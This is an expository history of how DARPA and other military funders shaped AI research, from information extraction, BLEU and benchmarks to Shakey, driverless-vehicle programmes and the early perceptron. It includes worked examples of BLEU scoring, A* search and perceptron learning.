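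The broader subject, *information extraction*, means turning text into database entries. *Information Extraction, Automatic*, an encyclopedia-style overview, traces it to work around the MUCs, but Grishman and Sundheim list three earlier projects: one on medical records at New York University, one on reports of broken naval equipment, and one for an Air Force laboratory. The conferences gave these separate efforts a common task and attracted many more researchers. Without the conferences, people would probably still have written programs to find names in text, but they might not have treated this as a separate research problem.

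### Searching large collections

DARPA and the intelligence agencies, including the CIA, set up a larger programme called TIPSTER in 1991. It paid for research on information extraction and *information retrieval* (finding the documents that answer a request). The programme included the 1993 MUC and the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST has run since 1992.

In a typical TREC test, every laboratory receives the same documents and list of requests. Its program returns a ranked list of documents for each request. The collections are too large for people to check every document, so NIST combines the top results from all the programs and has people judge only those. This method, called *pooling*, makes large tests practical. But it treats any document that no program ranked highly as irrelevant, so a new program may later get no credit for finding relevant documents that the original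 programs missed.

Researchers at Cranfield, a British college of aeronautics, ran this kind of test in the 1960s, before DARPA did. They compared search methods on a shared collection of about 1,400 documents, with money from the American National Science Foundation. TREC used collections hundreds of times larger, and many groups without TIPSTER contracts took part.

Researchers also needed text and recordings to train their programs. In 1992 DARPA provided the money to found the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, to collect such material and distribute it to laboratories. Church and Liberman recall that data was scarce at the time. Mark Liberman has run the consortium since it began, so he has an interest in its reputation, but other laboratories plainly depended on it. The planners of the 1995 MUC used its *Wall Street Journal* articles because they could pass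 them on to participants cheaply.

Other groups were also working on shared collections. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) had already put some of those newspaper articles on a CD-ROM, and Europeans founded a similar organisation in 1995. Shared collections would probably have appeared without DARPA, perhaps a few years later and on a smaller scale.

### Translation from Arabic and Chinese

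When DARPA returned to machine translation in the early 1990s, the groups it funded included one at IBM that had already begun to apply the statistical methods of speech recognition to translation. The IBM researchers used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. Their program learned from pairs of matching sentences which words and phrases usually correspond.

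In the early 2000s, DARPA's TIDES programme concentrated on translating Arabic and Chinese news into English. DARPA chose these languages because intelligence analysts needed to read them. NIST ran yearly tests, and the Linguistic Data Consortium supplied the translated texts. TIDES's successor, GALE, began in 2005 and added broadcasts and other spoken material.

Judging translations by hand, as the ALPAC committee had done, was slow. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and his colleagues at IBM, partly funded by DARPA, published an automatic scoring method called BLEU. It measures how many of the words and short phrases in a machine's translation also appear in a human translation.

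A simplified version of BLEU compares a machine's translation of a sentence with a person's. It finds the share of single words in the machine's translation that also appear in the person's, and the share of pairs of neighbouring words that do. It multiplies the two shares and takes the square root. A machine could get perfect shares by printing only a few words likely to match, so BLEU also lowers the score of any translation shorter than the person's. It multiplies the score by e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the person's translation and c the number in the machine's.

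| Machine's translation | Words matched | Pairs matched | Length factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the minister arrived in Cairo on Tuesday | 6/7 | 5/6 | 1 | 0.85 |
| the minister arrived on Monday in Cairo | 7/7 | 4/6 | 1 | 0.82 |
| the minister arrived in Cairo | 5/5 | 4/4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The first translation gets the day wrong but scores higher than the second, which is correct. The second loses points because it puts the day before the city, so two of its word pairs, "arrived on" and "Monday in", do not match the human translation. The full version of BLEU also counts runs of three and four words, which would widen the gap. BLEU can use several human translations to allow for differences in wording. Researchers calculate it over a whole test collection, where some of these scoring errors cancel out.

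With BLEU, researchers could test a change to a program in minutes. Builders of statistical systems could also adjust them automatically to raise the score. For GALE, DARPA adopted a slower measure that took more account of meaning. An editor corrected the machine's translation until it meant the same as a human translation, and the score depended on how many changes this took.

Companies without DARPA funding also used the tests. Google, which had hired Franz Och from a DARPA-funded group at the University of Southern California, came first in both the Arabic and the Chinese test in 2005. Google had its own reasons to work on translation, but the DARPA-funded tests let it show how good its system was.

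### Following the authors

The best statistical evidence of these programmes' influence comes from the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers. *Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky, 2012) used it to track how authors moved between subjects from 1980 to 2008. The full collection contained about 13,000 papers by 11,000 people, but the analysis left out the few papers from before 1980.

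They began with a *topic model*, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same papers. It produced 100 of these groups, or topics. Two senior researchers gave them names such as "Statistical Parsing" and discarded 27 that had no real subject, such as lists of common words. A paper and its authors belonged to a topic if the model attributed at least 10% of the paper's text to it.

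For each year, Anderson and colleagues counted how many people had published in every possible pair of topics. Two years were similar if the same pairs had many authors in common. When they grouped similar years together, they found four periods:

- **1980–1988:** stable communities worked on grammar, meaning and dialogue.
- **1989–1994:** the government's tests dominated, including the MUCs and the air travel task for speech.
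- **1995–2001:** authors kept changing topics, and no year closely resembled any other.
- **2002–2008:** the field settled on statistical methods and work in many languages.

Nobody had told the program when the government's tests took place, so the match with the second period is striking.

Anderson and colleagues next traced how people moved between topics. They divided the years into three-year blocks and counted how many authors published on one topic in one block and on another in the next. They then sorted the topics into nine clusters, grouping topics that authors had entered and left at about the same times. To measure the flow between two clusters, they averaged the counts over every pair of topics with one from each cluster.

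In the late 1980s researchers moved into a cluster of government-sponsored topics, which consisted of the Message Understanding Conferences (MUCs), the air travel task and speech recognition. By the early 1990s this was the main area of activity. MUC researchers then began to move into a cluster called "Probabilistic Methods", which at that stage was mostly about how to run experiments and measure results. Some later worked on named-entity recognition with programs that learned from labelled examples. MUC researchers seem to have first brought the habit of scoring their work to other subjects, and many of the statistical techniques seem to have followed.

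Anderson and colleagues also measured how many people stayed in the field. Among authors with at least ten papers, they divided the number who published in both of two consecutive three-year blocks by the number who published in either. If 100 people published in each block and 50 published in both, the result would be 50/150, or 33%. This measure rose sharply when the government's tests began and fell when they ended, but remained above its earlier level.

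Of the 50 most prolific people who first appeared in the archive in 1989, 25 worked on speech recognition. After the tests ended, 16 of those 25 never published in the ACL's conferences again. The other nine stayed, mostly by moving into research on text. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the government's tests had "a transformative effect on the field" and formed a bridge to modern statistical methods.

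An earlier study of the same archive helps to expose a serious problem with this conclusion. In *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, Hall, Jurafsky and Manning (2008) noticed a huge rise in papers on speech recognition from 1989 to 1994. In exactly those years, DARPA held its Speech and Natural Language Workshop, whose papers are in the archive, and strongly encouraged the researchers it funded to attend. A speech researcher who had published elsewhere for years would therefore seem to enter the field in 1989, and could seem to leave it in 1995 without having changed subject.

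The same problem affects the four periods. The typical words of the air travel topic include "darpa" and "workshop", so the topic partly reflects where the papers appeared. Repeating the analysis without the papers from the workshops and the MUCs would show how much this matters.

The design also has no comparison group. It does not record who received money, so it cannot show whether funded researchers changed topics more than others did. A flow from one topic to another does not mean that the first caused the second, or even that the author had left the first. The nine speech researchers who turned to text are better evidence of steering, because they kept publishing after the workshops had stopped, but they are too few to explain a change in the whole field.

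### Whether statistical methods needed DARPA

According to Church and Liberman, very few papers at the ACL's conferences were statistical in 1990, and almost all were by 2000. DARPA's tests covered the start of that decade, but several other things had also changed.

Hall and colleagues found that papers on probabilistic models began to increase around 1988, before the first scored MUC and the first of DARPA's workshops. They examined the ten papers from that year that best fitted the probabilistic and related topics, and six were about speech or came from authors who had published on it, including researchers at IBM and AT&T. One of these papers introduced IBM's statistical approach to translation. The new methods therefore came into the study of text from speech research, much of it at companies that funded their own work.

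Research on meaning had also been declining since 1978. Its share of papers fell even though Hall and colleagues counted information extraction for the MUCs as part of the subject. DARPA's tests did not start the decline, though they may have sped it up.

Kenneth Church, who was at AT&T, recalls that he and others made the change for practical reasons. They had far more text than before and were tired of trying to solve very hard problems, so they turned to easier ones, such as labelling words as nouns or verbs, for which counting worked well. John Makhoul of BBN stresses computing power. He recalls that linguists had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering", and that earlier computers were too slow to train large ones.

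These explanations do not rule out a role for DARPA, which paid for some of the data and speech research and held workshops that brought speech and text researchers together. Church and a colleague presented work on word probabilities at the 1989 workshop, and Eric Brill presented an influential program for labelling words at the 1992 one. Computational linguistics would likely have become statistical by about 2000 anyway. DARPA probably sped up the change, and had more influence over which problems researchers tried the new methods on. For example, few of them would have chosen to work on filling in forms about kidnappings in Colombia without a government sponsor.

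### Benchmarks and the narrowing of research

A *benchmark* is a fixed task, dataset and score that researchers use to compare systems, and most AI papers now report results on at least one. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Koch and Peterson trace this practice to DARPA. They interviewed 45 people, including officials who had introduced the benchmarks, and analysed 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018.

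According to Koch and Peterson, early AI researchers had plenty of money but no agreed way to settle arguments. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, proposed scored contests in speech recognition. Charles Wayne ran the first in 1987, between a system from Carnegie Mellon that used written rules and a statistical one from BBN. The statistical system won narrowly that year and easily the next, when five more teams took part. Koch and Peterson argue that these contests ended a dispute that years of debate had not resolved, and that researchers in other parts of AI then copied them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likewise credits DARPA with helping to shift AI from symbolic methods to machine learning.

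Koch and Peterson probably give DARPA too much credit. They describe the contests as an intervention in an "AI winter", but federal spending on AI more than doubled between 1984 and 1988. They also write that DARPA decided which problems mattered and how to divide them into tasks, but researchers outnumbered officials at the meeting that produced named-entity recognition. Machine learning also had a source of benchmarks that was independent of DARPA's contests. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to use. The collection became the UCI Machine Learning Repository.

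They worry most that benchmarks later made small improvements the safest way to get published, just as yearly scoring could make them the safest way to keep a grant. They found that research on several rival approaches stagnated after 2013, while work on deep learning grew enormously. They call the result a "monoculture", after the practice of farming a single crop. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems with AI testing, repeats the argument.

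DARPA's contests are hard to blame for this because, by Koch and Peterson's own account, many different methods flourished during the 1990s and 2000s, when benchmarks were already common. Neural networks took over only when researchers had much larger datasets and faster chips. Koch and Peterson give this more weight in a later version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, where they argue that benchmarks and deep learning strengthened each other, because large networks were good at raising scores and too opaque to judge in other ways. The new abstract does not mention the government's intervention, which was prominent in the old one.

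Researchers who lived through the change disagree about whether it was an improvement. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 people who study language processing. The older ones remembered a small community where everyone knew each other and judged a program by whether it did something no machine had done before. One described DARPA's early funding as "patient money" that came with no required results, but said that after Anthony Tether became director in 2001, the attitude was "show me the metrics", with new tests every year.

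Some interviewees regretted the loss of risky projects and thought the demand for immediate results had held back neural networks until about 2011. Others welcomed the tests. One said that comparing results "really brought people together to exchange ideas", and another said that measurement helped the field give up elegant methods that did not work well.

The interviews are good evidence of how the change felt but weaker evidence of its causes. Interviewees disagreed about when it happened. Some named Tether, while others named Sears and Wayne, who had started about fifteen years earlier. Gururaja and colleagues also found many of their subjects through other subjects' recommendations, so they could easily have missed people who left the field because they disliked its direction. One interviewee mentioned colleagues from linguistics departments who had left for that reason.

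Critics now object to benchmarks for reasons that have little to do with DARPA. *Position* (2026), which argues for judging research by its ideas, notes that the choice of test set or a random difference in training can matter more than the method being tested. Keeping test data hidden has also become harder. In 1995, MUC participants simply promised not to look at the *Wall Street Journal* for 1993 and 1994. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that today's models train on huge amounts of web text, so nobody can be sure exactly what text they were trained on.

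The military is short of tests for its own needs. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted 54 studies on benchmarks for language models in 2022 and 8,208 in 2025. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* nevertheless called for a surge in benchmarks designed for military uses and for strategy.

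## Robots and driverless vehicles, from Shakey to the prize challenges

A self-driving vehicle could scout enemy territory or carry supplies for an army without risking a crew. American military agencies have pursued this technology since the 1960s, mainly by funding a research contract with few constraints, a defence company working to a schedule of demonstrations, and a university laboratory with more time, and by offering cash prizes.

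### Shakey

In April 1964 a group at the Stanford Research Institute led by Charles Rosen proposed the first of these projects, asking the Pentagon to support work on "intelligent automata", machines that could do jobs normally needing human control. *Research in Intelligent Automata (Phase I)* (Nilsson, 1964), which set out the group's case, listed "tank-like patrol vehicles" that would gather information in hostile territory, as well as robots to explore the moon, a system for controlling a city's traffic and a chess program.

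In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (2010) recalls many trips to the Pentagon to interest ARPA in a mobile robot. Ivan Sutherland, then head of IPTO, wrote a statement of work in November 1964, and the contract started in March 1966. By then the official application was reconnaissance, but Peter Hart, who worked on the robot, says in *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) that Rosen wanted a test bed that would combine all the branches of AI in one machine for the first time. ARPA eventually provided $750,000, according to The Robot Report.

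The robot was a rack of electronics on wheels with a television camera, a laser range finder and touch sensors. It shook when it stopped, so the team called it Shakey. A large computer controlled it by radio. The team kept the hardware simple to concentrate on planning, according to the project's reports, collected in *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984). The team gave Shakey no arm and tested it in a few rooms containing large blocks. They painted the blocks red, grey or white because black ones did not reflect enough light for the range finder.

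To cross a room, Shakey needed the shortest path around the blocks. Hart, Nilsson and Bertram Raphael invented a search method for this called *A\**. It gives each point the robot might pass through a score:

score = distance travelled to reach the point + straight-line distance from there to the goal

Suppose Shakey can pass a block on the left or the right. The left corner is 3 metres from the robot and 8 metres in a straight line from the goal, so it scores 11. The right corner is 5 metres from the robot and 4 from the goal, so it scores 9, and the program explores that side first. If a second block on the right makes that route 12 metres long, the program goes back and tries the left. The straight-line distance is never longer than the real one, so the program cannot reject the shortest route by overestimating its length. Software for driving directions and computer games still uses versions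 of A\*.

Shakey needed a plan for tasks that took several steps, such as pushing a box in another room. The team's first planner tried to prove by logic that a suitable sequence of actions existed. Programmers had to tell it everything an action left unchanged, for example that pushing one box did not move the others. Working through all these statements used up the computer's memory on any plan longer than two or three steps.

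Nilsson and Richard Fikes solved this problem in about 1970 with STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. It assumed that everything stayed the same unless an action's description listed a change. A description had three parts, shown here for going through a door from room 1 to room 2:

- **Preconditions:** Shakey is in room 1, and the door is open.
- **Delete list:** Shakey is in room 1.
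- **Add list:** Shakey is in room 2.

STRIPS worked backwards from the goal. If the goal was to have a box in room 2 against the wall, it searched for an action that would achieve this and found "push the box to the wall". Shakey had to be next to the box to push it, so it first had to be in room 2. It could get there by going through the door, and the conditions for that action were already met. The finished plan was to go through the door, go to the box and push it to the wall. A plan of about six actions took around two minutes to compute.

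Most later planning programs describe actions the way STRIPS did, although few use STRIPS itself. The method is not specific to reconnaissance. A visiting general asked whether the team could mount a 36-inch blade on Shakey, but the robot was far from ready for a battlefield. Nothing in its rooms moved unless Shakey moved it, and the robot could not accept a new task until it had finished the last one.

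DARPA declined to continue the Shakey project, which ended in 1972, a year before the Lighthill report criticised robotics in Britain. Nilsson attributes the decision to the agency's new emphasis on applications. Edward Feigenbaum recalls, in the paper by Kuipers and colleagues, that the money moved to speech understanding and to programs based on expert knowledge.

The SRI group then persuaded DARPA to pay for a "computer-based consultant". In *Artificial Intelligence*, Hart, Fikes and colleagues (1972) made it the new focus of their research. Nilsson describes the project as largely a continuation of Shakey, with a person rather than a robot carrying out the computer's plans. It had "obvious military relevance", but the group could go on studying planning and vision.

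DARPA's demand for applications therefore led the group to give up its robot, but the group kept its main research questions. Planning also had civilian support elsewhere. In 1975 and 1976, the British Science Research Council paid for a planner at Edinburgh that resembled one from SRI. Without ARPA, researchers would probably still have developed automatic planning, but few other sponsors would have bought a laboratory a robot and a large computer to run it.

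### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

Robot vehicles were still extremely slow at the end of the 1970s. In 1979 a camera-guided cart at Stanford took about five hours to cross 20 metres of obstacles. DARPA's 1983 plan for Strategic Computing called for a vehicle that would follow 20 km of road at up to 10 km/h in 1985 and drive among other vehicles at up to 90 km/h by the early 1990s.

Researchers had warned that this was too ambitious. Clinton Kelly, who ran the programme's applications, asked experts in computer vision what they thought was feasible and "sort of added twenty percent", according to the Good Science Project. The Army, the intended customer, had no pressing need for a robot scout and did not help pay for the early work.

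In 1984, DARPA gave the defence company Martin Marietta the main contract for the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV), worth $10.6 million over 42 months. The company built the ALV on an eight-wheeled chassis, with a video camera and later a laser scanner. The University of Maryland supplied software that found the edges of the road in each image. The computer worked out the centre line from these and steered along it. If an image differed too much from the previous ones, the computer ignored it and followed a path calculated from the earlier images.

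In May 1985 DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) followed about 1 km of road in roughly 1,000 seconds. Nilsson reports that it covered 4 km at 10 km/h in 1986 and reached 20 km/h in 1987, though the Good Science Project dates the 20 km/h speed to 1986. The ALV passed its early demonstrations, but the first was far easier than DARPA's published plan had called for.

The vision system was unreliable. It was confused by shadows, mud that other vehicles had left on the road, and the low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the tarmac. The engineers had little time to solve these problems because they were always preparing for the next demonstration. For one demonstration, they used obstacle-avoidance software that worked on the test road but failed in a car park.

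The ALV achieved its most impressive results off-road. In August 1987 it crossed open country by itself, steering around gullies, bushes and rocks. Over about a year of such trials, it drove at 3.5 to 5 km/h and completed about 75% of its runs.

In November 1987 a panel of officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon told them that the project was "too much demo-driven", and that the company spent its time looking for existing techniques that would pass the next test. DARPA dropped the demonstrations and offered the vehicle to researchers as a test bed, but few wanted to use it. One Army officer had complained that the vehicle would be an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white. The agency cancelled the project in April 1988.

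The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) steered research by drawing money and people into computer vision. DARPA's annual budget for computer vision rose from $2–3 million to $8–9 million. But the deadlines that justified this money to Congress also gave the main contractor a reason to avoid untested ideas.

### ALVINN and the Navlab

Ronald Ohlander, who managed vision research at DARPA, had anticipated this problem. In 1985 he decided to pay for a second, smaller vehicle at a university, partly because he wanted "to just see what a university could do with a lot less money." Carnegie Mellon got the contract, and from early 1986 DARPA provided $1.2 million for the first two vehicles. The university's vehicle, the Navlab, was a converted Chevrolet van with room for computers and for graduate students, who could correct the software on the spot.

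Carnegie Mellon had no yearly demonstrations to pass, so its researchers could try methods that were slow but promising. Most road-following programs used rules written by engineers to find the road. Dean Pomerleau, a student of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, tried a neural network that learned to steer from examples, which he described in *ALVINN*.

ALVINN, short for "Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network", took in a coarse camera image of 30 by 32 points, an even coarser image from a laser range finder, and one value for the brightness of the road, for a total of 1,217 numbers. These passed through 29 intermediate units to 45 output units, each standing for a direction, from sharp left to sharp right. The van steered in the direction of the most active output unit.

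Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads, each paired with the correct steering direction, because collecting enough real ones would have been difficult. After 40 passes through the pictures, the network chose a direction within two units of the correct one about 90% of the time when tested on new artificial roads.

Training ALVINN took half an hour. Other groups at Carnegie Mellon had needed many months to tune conventional software that drove about as accurately. ALVINN steered the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. The conventional program drove the same path at one metre per second, but on a faster computer. Pomerleau had tested the network only in sunny autumn weather and thought it too early to say which method was better.

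Pomerleau quickly improved ALVINN. The version in his *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* learned in under five minutes by watching a person drive. In 1995 he and another student travelled from Washington, D.C. to San Diego in a later Navlab, which drove itself for 98% of the way. Its software combined ideas from ALVINN with a road model more like the ALV's.

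The Office of Naval Research, DARPA and the NSF all supported the first ALVINN paper. One of the DARPA contracts, which the Army supervised, was titled "Road Following". DARPA had chosen the problem and supplied the van, and a student came up with the method. A civilian sponsor could have paid for the same neural network, but nobody else in the United States was spending as much on vehicles to test it in.

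### Motorway driving in Europe

Ernst Dickmanns, an aerospace engineer in Munich, had already fitted cameras and computers to a Mercedes van. In 1987 the van drove itself at up to 96 km/h on an empty stretch of autobahn, almost five times the ALV's top speed. Its software predicted where the edges of the lane should appear in the next image and examined only those parts, which greatly reduced the computing needed. The American researchers knew about his work, and Pomerleau cited it as an example of a fixed method that could not adapt to new conditions.

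From 1987 to 1995 European carmakers, universities and governments worked together on Prometheus, a civilian programme to make road traffic safer and more efficient. For the programme, Dickmanns and Daimler-Benz equipped two large saloon cars to follow a lane, keep their distance and change lanes. In 1994 the cars drove on a busy motorway near Paris at up to 130 km/h. The next year one of them travelled from Munich to Denmark and back, driving itself for about 95% of the distance and at times exceeding 170 km/h.

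So driverless vehicles did not depend on a military sponsor, although Dickmanns taught at a university that the German armed forces run for their officers. His task was also easier in some respects than the one DARPA set. A motorway has painted lines, gentle curves and no gullies, whereas DARPA wanted a vehicle that could leave the road.

Carmakers did not turn the Prometheus cars into a driverless product. Their customers expected to drive, so the companies had more use for features that helped a driver, such as cruise control that keeps a safe distance from the car in front. Computers and sensors were also still too bulky and unreliable for a driverless car.

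### The prize races

Congress set a goal in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001 that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. Remotely controlled vehicles would count towards the goal, but they need an operator and a radio link that an enemy can jam. DARPA already had contractors working on autonomous vehicles, and its director, Anthony Tether, wanted ideas from people who did not normally work for the Pentagon. Congress had recently allowed the agency to award prizes, so he offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could finish a desert course fastest.

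A grant or contract pays for work in advance, and an official decides who is likely to do it well. With a prize, the sponsor describes a result and pays whoever achieves it. DARPA did not need to judge proposals or choose a method, and it paid nothing if everyone failed. Entrants had to find their own money and accept that they would probably lose it.

Suppose 20 teams each spend $500,000 trying to win a $2 million prize. The sponsor gets $10 million worth of work for $2 million, and 19 teams win nothing. A team will accept those odds only if it also wants publicity or experience, or has a backer who does. Prizes therefore suit goals that are exciting and easy to check. They are less suitable for theoretical work, or for laboratories that need money upfront to pay their students.

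In March 2004, fifteen vehicles set off on a course of about 142 miles through the Mojave Desert. Carnegie Mellon's entry went farthest, getting stuck after a little over 7 miles. Nobody won the prize, and DARPA doubled it for a second race.

Only 19 months later, in October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. Stanley, a Volkswagen modified by a Stanford team, won in just under seven hours, averaging 19 miles per hour. Two vehicles from Carnegie Mellon finished second and third.

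DARPA gave the teams the route as a list of satellite-navigation points two hours before the start, so the vehicles only had to stay on the track and avoid obstacles. Carnegie Mellon's team spent much of the two hours planning in detail with maps and aerial images. Stanford relied more on machine learning. Its vehicle, Stanley, had lasers that could measure the ground only a short distance ahead, which was not far enough for high speeds. When the lasers detected a flat patch of ground, the computer recorded how that patch looked in the camera image. It then searched the image for similar ground farther away, and slowed the vehicle if it found none. The computer kept updating its model of safe ground as the desert changed.

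Stanley's software also used an older design with several layers, with simple actions at the bottom and planning above them. Robohub's *Shakey is first robot to receive IEEE Milestone award* traces this design to Shakey.

The third race, in November 2007, took place on the streets of a disused air base in California. Vehicles had to cover about 60 miles in under six hours while obeying traffic laws, merging and parking among other robots and human-driven cars. Six vehicles finished. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won $2 million, and Stanford's Junior came second. Both used descendants of A\* to find their way through car parks.

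DARPA offered the prizes in addition to ordinary funding. Before the 2007 race, it gave eleven teams, including the eventual top two, contracts worth up to $1 million each. Carnegie Mellon had also been building robot vehicles with DARPA's money for two decades, and Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, had moved there from Carnegie Mellon in 2003. Many of the leading competitors had trained on earlier military-funded projects, and the races gave them a reason to work on the same problem at the same time.

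The races also brought in new people. Dave Hall, who ran a loudspeaker company called Velodyne, entered the desert races and then designed a laser scanner that spun to measure distances in every direction. Five of the six vehicles that finished in 2007 carried one. A conventional call for proposals would have been less likely to reach him.

### From the races to commercial cars

In 2009 Google started a self-driving car project led by Thrun. He recruited people from several teams, including Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning entry in 2007. By November 2014 the project's cars had driven more than 700,000 miles, according to Kuipers and colleagues. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016 and later opened a driverless taxi service. Urmson went on to co-found Aurora, which develops driverless lorries. Dave Ferguson, another member of the Carnegie Mellon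 team, worked at Google before co-founding the delivery company Nuro.

Several things had changed since Prometheus. New laser scanners measured the shape of a street directly, so a computer no longer had to infer it from shadows and painted lines. Google had detailed maps and enough profit to wait many years for a return. Unlike a carmaker, it did not already sell cars for people to drive. The possible market was also much larger than the Army's, because a company could save a driver's wages on every trip.

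The races probably affected when driverless cars arrived more than whether they would. European engineers had already shown that cars could drive themselves on motorways, and better computers would have led someone to try city streets. But Google would have found it harder to assemble a team in 2009 without a recent contest that had trained dozens of engineers and publicly ranked their work. The armed forces gained less, and came nowhere near the goal of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015.

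### Rescue robots and rough ground

DARPA next offered prizes for robots that could work in disasters, which had a smaller market. It announced the Robotics Challenge after the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, where radiation kept workers away from damaged equipment. At the final in June 2015, robots had to drive a small vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, cross rubble, climb stairs and complete a surprise task. People operated them remotely over a connection that DARPA deliberately interrupted, so the robots needed to do some things by themselves.

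A team from the Korean research university KAIST won the $2 million first prize by completing all eight tasks in under 45 minutes. Its robot could kneel and roll on wheels, which made it less likely to fall over. Many of the others fell, some while opening the door or getting out of the vehicle. DARPA had again mixed prizes with other support, paying some teams in advance and lending several of them Atlas, a humanoid robot built by Boston Dynamics.

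The contest did not quickly lead to an industry comparable to driverless taxis. A taxi firm can start with good roads in one city, but a rescue robot has to work in places nobody has prepared for it, and disasters are too rare to create steady demand. Google bought Boston Dynamics in 2013, during the contest, but sold it a few years later.

DARPA has since returned to off-road driving with its RACER programme, which began in the early 2020s. The agency gave research teams identical vehicles and tested their software on the same rough ground. The teams work under contract rather than for a prize. Companies that run driverless taxis rely on detailed maps and marked lanes, so they have little reason to pay for software that can drive without them.

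## Neural networks, from the Navy's perceptron to deep learning

The neural network that steered Carnegie Mellon's van in the late 1980s descended from the perceptron. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, had built the perceptron thirty years earlier with money from the Office of Naval Research. Deep learning, now the dominant method in AI, also descends from the perceptron. For about fifteen years between the perceptron and the van, few American researchers worked on neural networks, and historians and participants disagree about how much the funders were responsible.

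### How a perceptron learns

The first full machine, the Mark I, detected simple patterns through 400 light sensors. Fixed wires, laid mostly at random, ran from the sensors to 512 "association units", and adjustable connections linked these units to eight output units. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reports that a small electric motor set the strength of each adjustable connection and that the machine filled a room.

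An output unit multiplies each signal it receives by the strength of the connection, adds up the results and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. During training, someone shows the machine a pattern and checks the output. If a unit is off when it should be on, the machine strengthens the connections that carried a signal. If the unit is on when it should be off, the machine weakens them. The rule is:

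new strength = old strength + step × (correct output − actual output) × input

"On" counts as 1 and "off" as 0, and the step sets the size of each change.

Suppose two light sensors control a lamp that should come on only when both detect light. The threshold is 1, the step is 0.5, and the two connections start with strengths of 0.2 and 1.2.

| Sensors that see light | Total | Lamp | Correct answer | Strengths afterwards |
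|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second only | 1.2 | On | Off | 0.2 and 0.7 |
| Both | 0.9 | Off | On | 0.7 and 1.2 |
| Second only | 1.2 | On | Off | 0.7 and 0.7 |
| Both | 1.4 | On | On | 0.7 and 0.7 |
| First only | 0.7 | Off | Off | 0.7 and 0.7 |

After three corrections the lamp gives the right answer every time. Rosenblatt proved in 1960 that if a solution exists, this procedure always finds one in a finite number of steps.

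For some simple problems, no connection strengths work. Suppose the lamp should come on when exactly one sensor sees light, a rule known as *exclusive-or*. Each connection must reach the threshold by itself, so each needs a strength of at least 1. When both sensors see light, the total is at least 2, and the lamp comes on when it should stay off. Changing the threshold does not help. It must be above zero to keep the lamp off in the dark, and if two strengths each reach a positive threshold, their sum does too.

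A second layer solves the problem. One unit can detect light at either sensor and another can detect light at both, and the lamp can come on when the first unit is on and the second is off. The Mark I's association units formed an extra layer of this kind, but their incoming connections were fixed, so the machine was limited to whatever the random wiring let them detect. Rosenblatt had no reliable way to train more than one layer, because his rule did not specify which of the earlier connections to change when the lamp was wrong.

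### The quarrel with symbolic AI

The Office of Naval Research presented the perceptron to the press in Washington in 1958. An Oklahoma newspaper ran the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks", and Rosenblatt later compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". Marshall Yovits, who managed Rosenblatt's Navy funding, told Olazaran that a government agency needed publicity to keep its public support.

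The publicity irritated researchers who favoured symbolic AI, especially Marvin Minsky of MIT. He and Rosenblatt had been at the same high school in New York, and their arguments at conferences became well known. In the mid-1960s Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had recently joined him at MIT, set out to prove what perceptrons could not do. They published the results in the 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Their proofs applied to networks with one layer of adjustable connections. They also judged, without proof, that networks with more layers would be a dead end.

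Funding was part of Minsky and Papert's motive for criticizing neural network research. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" although they didn't seem to be getting anywhere. Papert wrote in 1988 that he and Minsky had been driven partly by the waste of "funding and research energy" on misleading uses of neural networks.

The two men later described the book's effect differently. In 1981 Minsky said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969, but "our book put a stop to those". Papert, writing after neural networks had become popular again, complained that AI researchers had misused the book as proof that all neural networks were bad. He pointed out that more than half of it described things perceptrons could do. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay in The Daily Papert, he mocked the usual history as a fairy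 tale about two sisters, one natural and one artificial, though he admitted he was not a neutral observer.

### Why the research stopped

Most of the American work had ended before *Perceptrons* appeared. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had developed a learning rule in 1960, independently of Rosenblatt. It changed each connection in proportion to the error, whereas Rosenblatt's rule always made changes of the same size. Widrow's group had left the field by 1969. Widrow considered the proofs in *Perceptrons* irrelevant because his machines were more sophisticated than the ones Minsky and Papert had studied. His group had named its device Adaline, for "adaptive linear neuron", but changed "neuron" to "element" when neural networks became unpopular.

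A second group, under Charles Rosen at the Stanford Research Institute, had built a neural network machine called Minos. Its funding ran out in 1966, the year ARPA's contract for the robot Shakey began, and the group moved to symbolic AI. Money from ARPA, the group's new sponsor, made this change easier but did not necessarily cause it. Rosen had already proposed the robot in 1964, and most of his colleagues no longer thought it practical to continue with neural networks.

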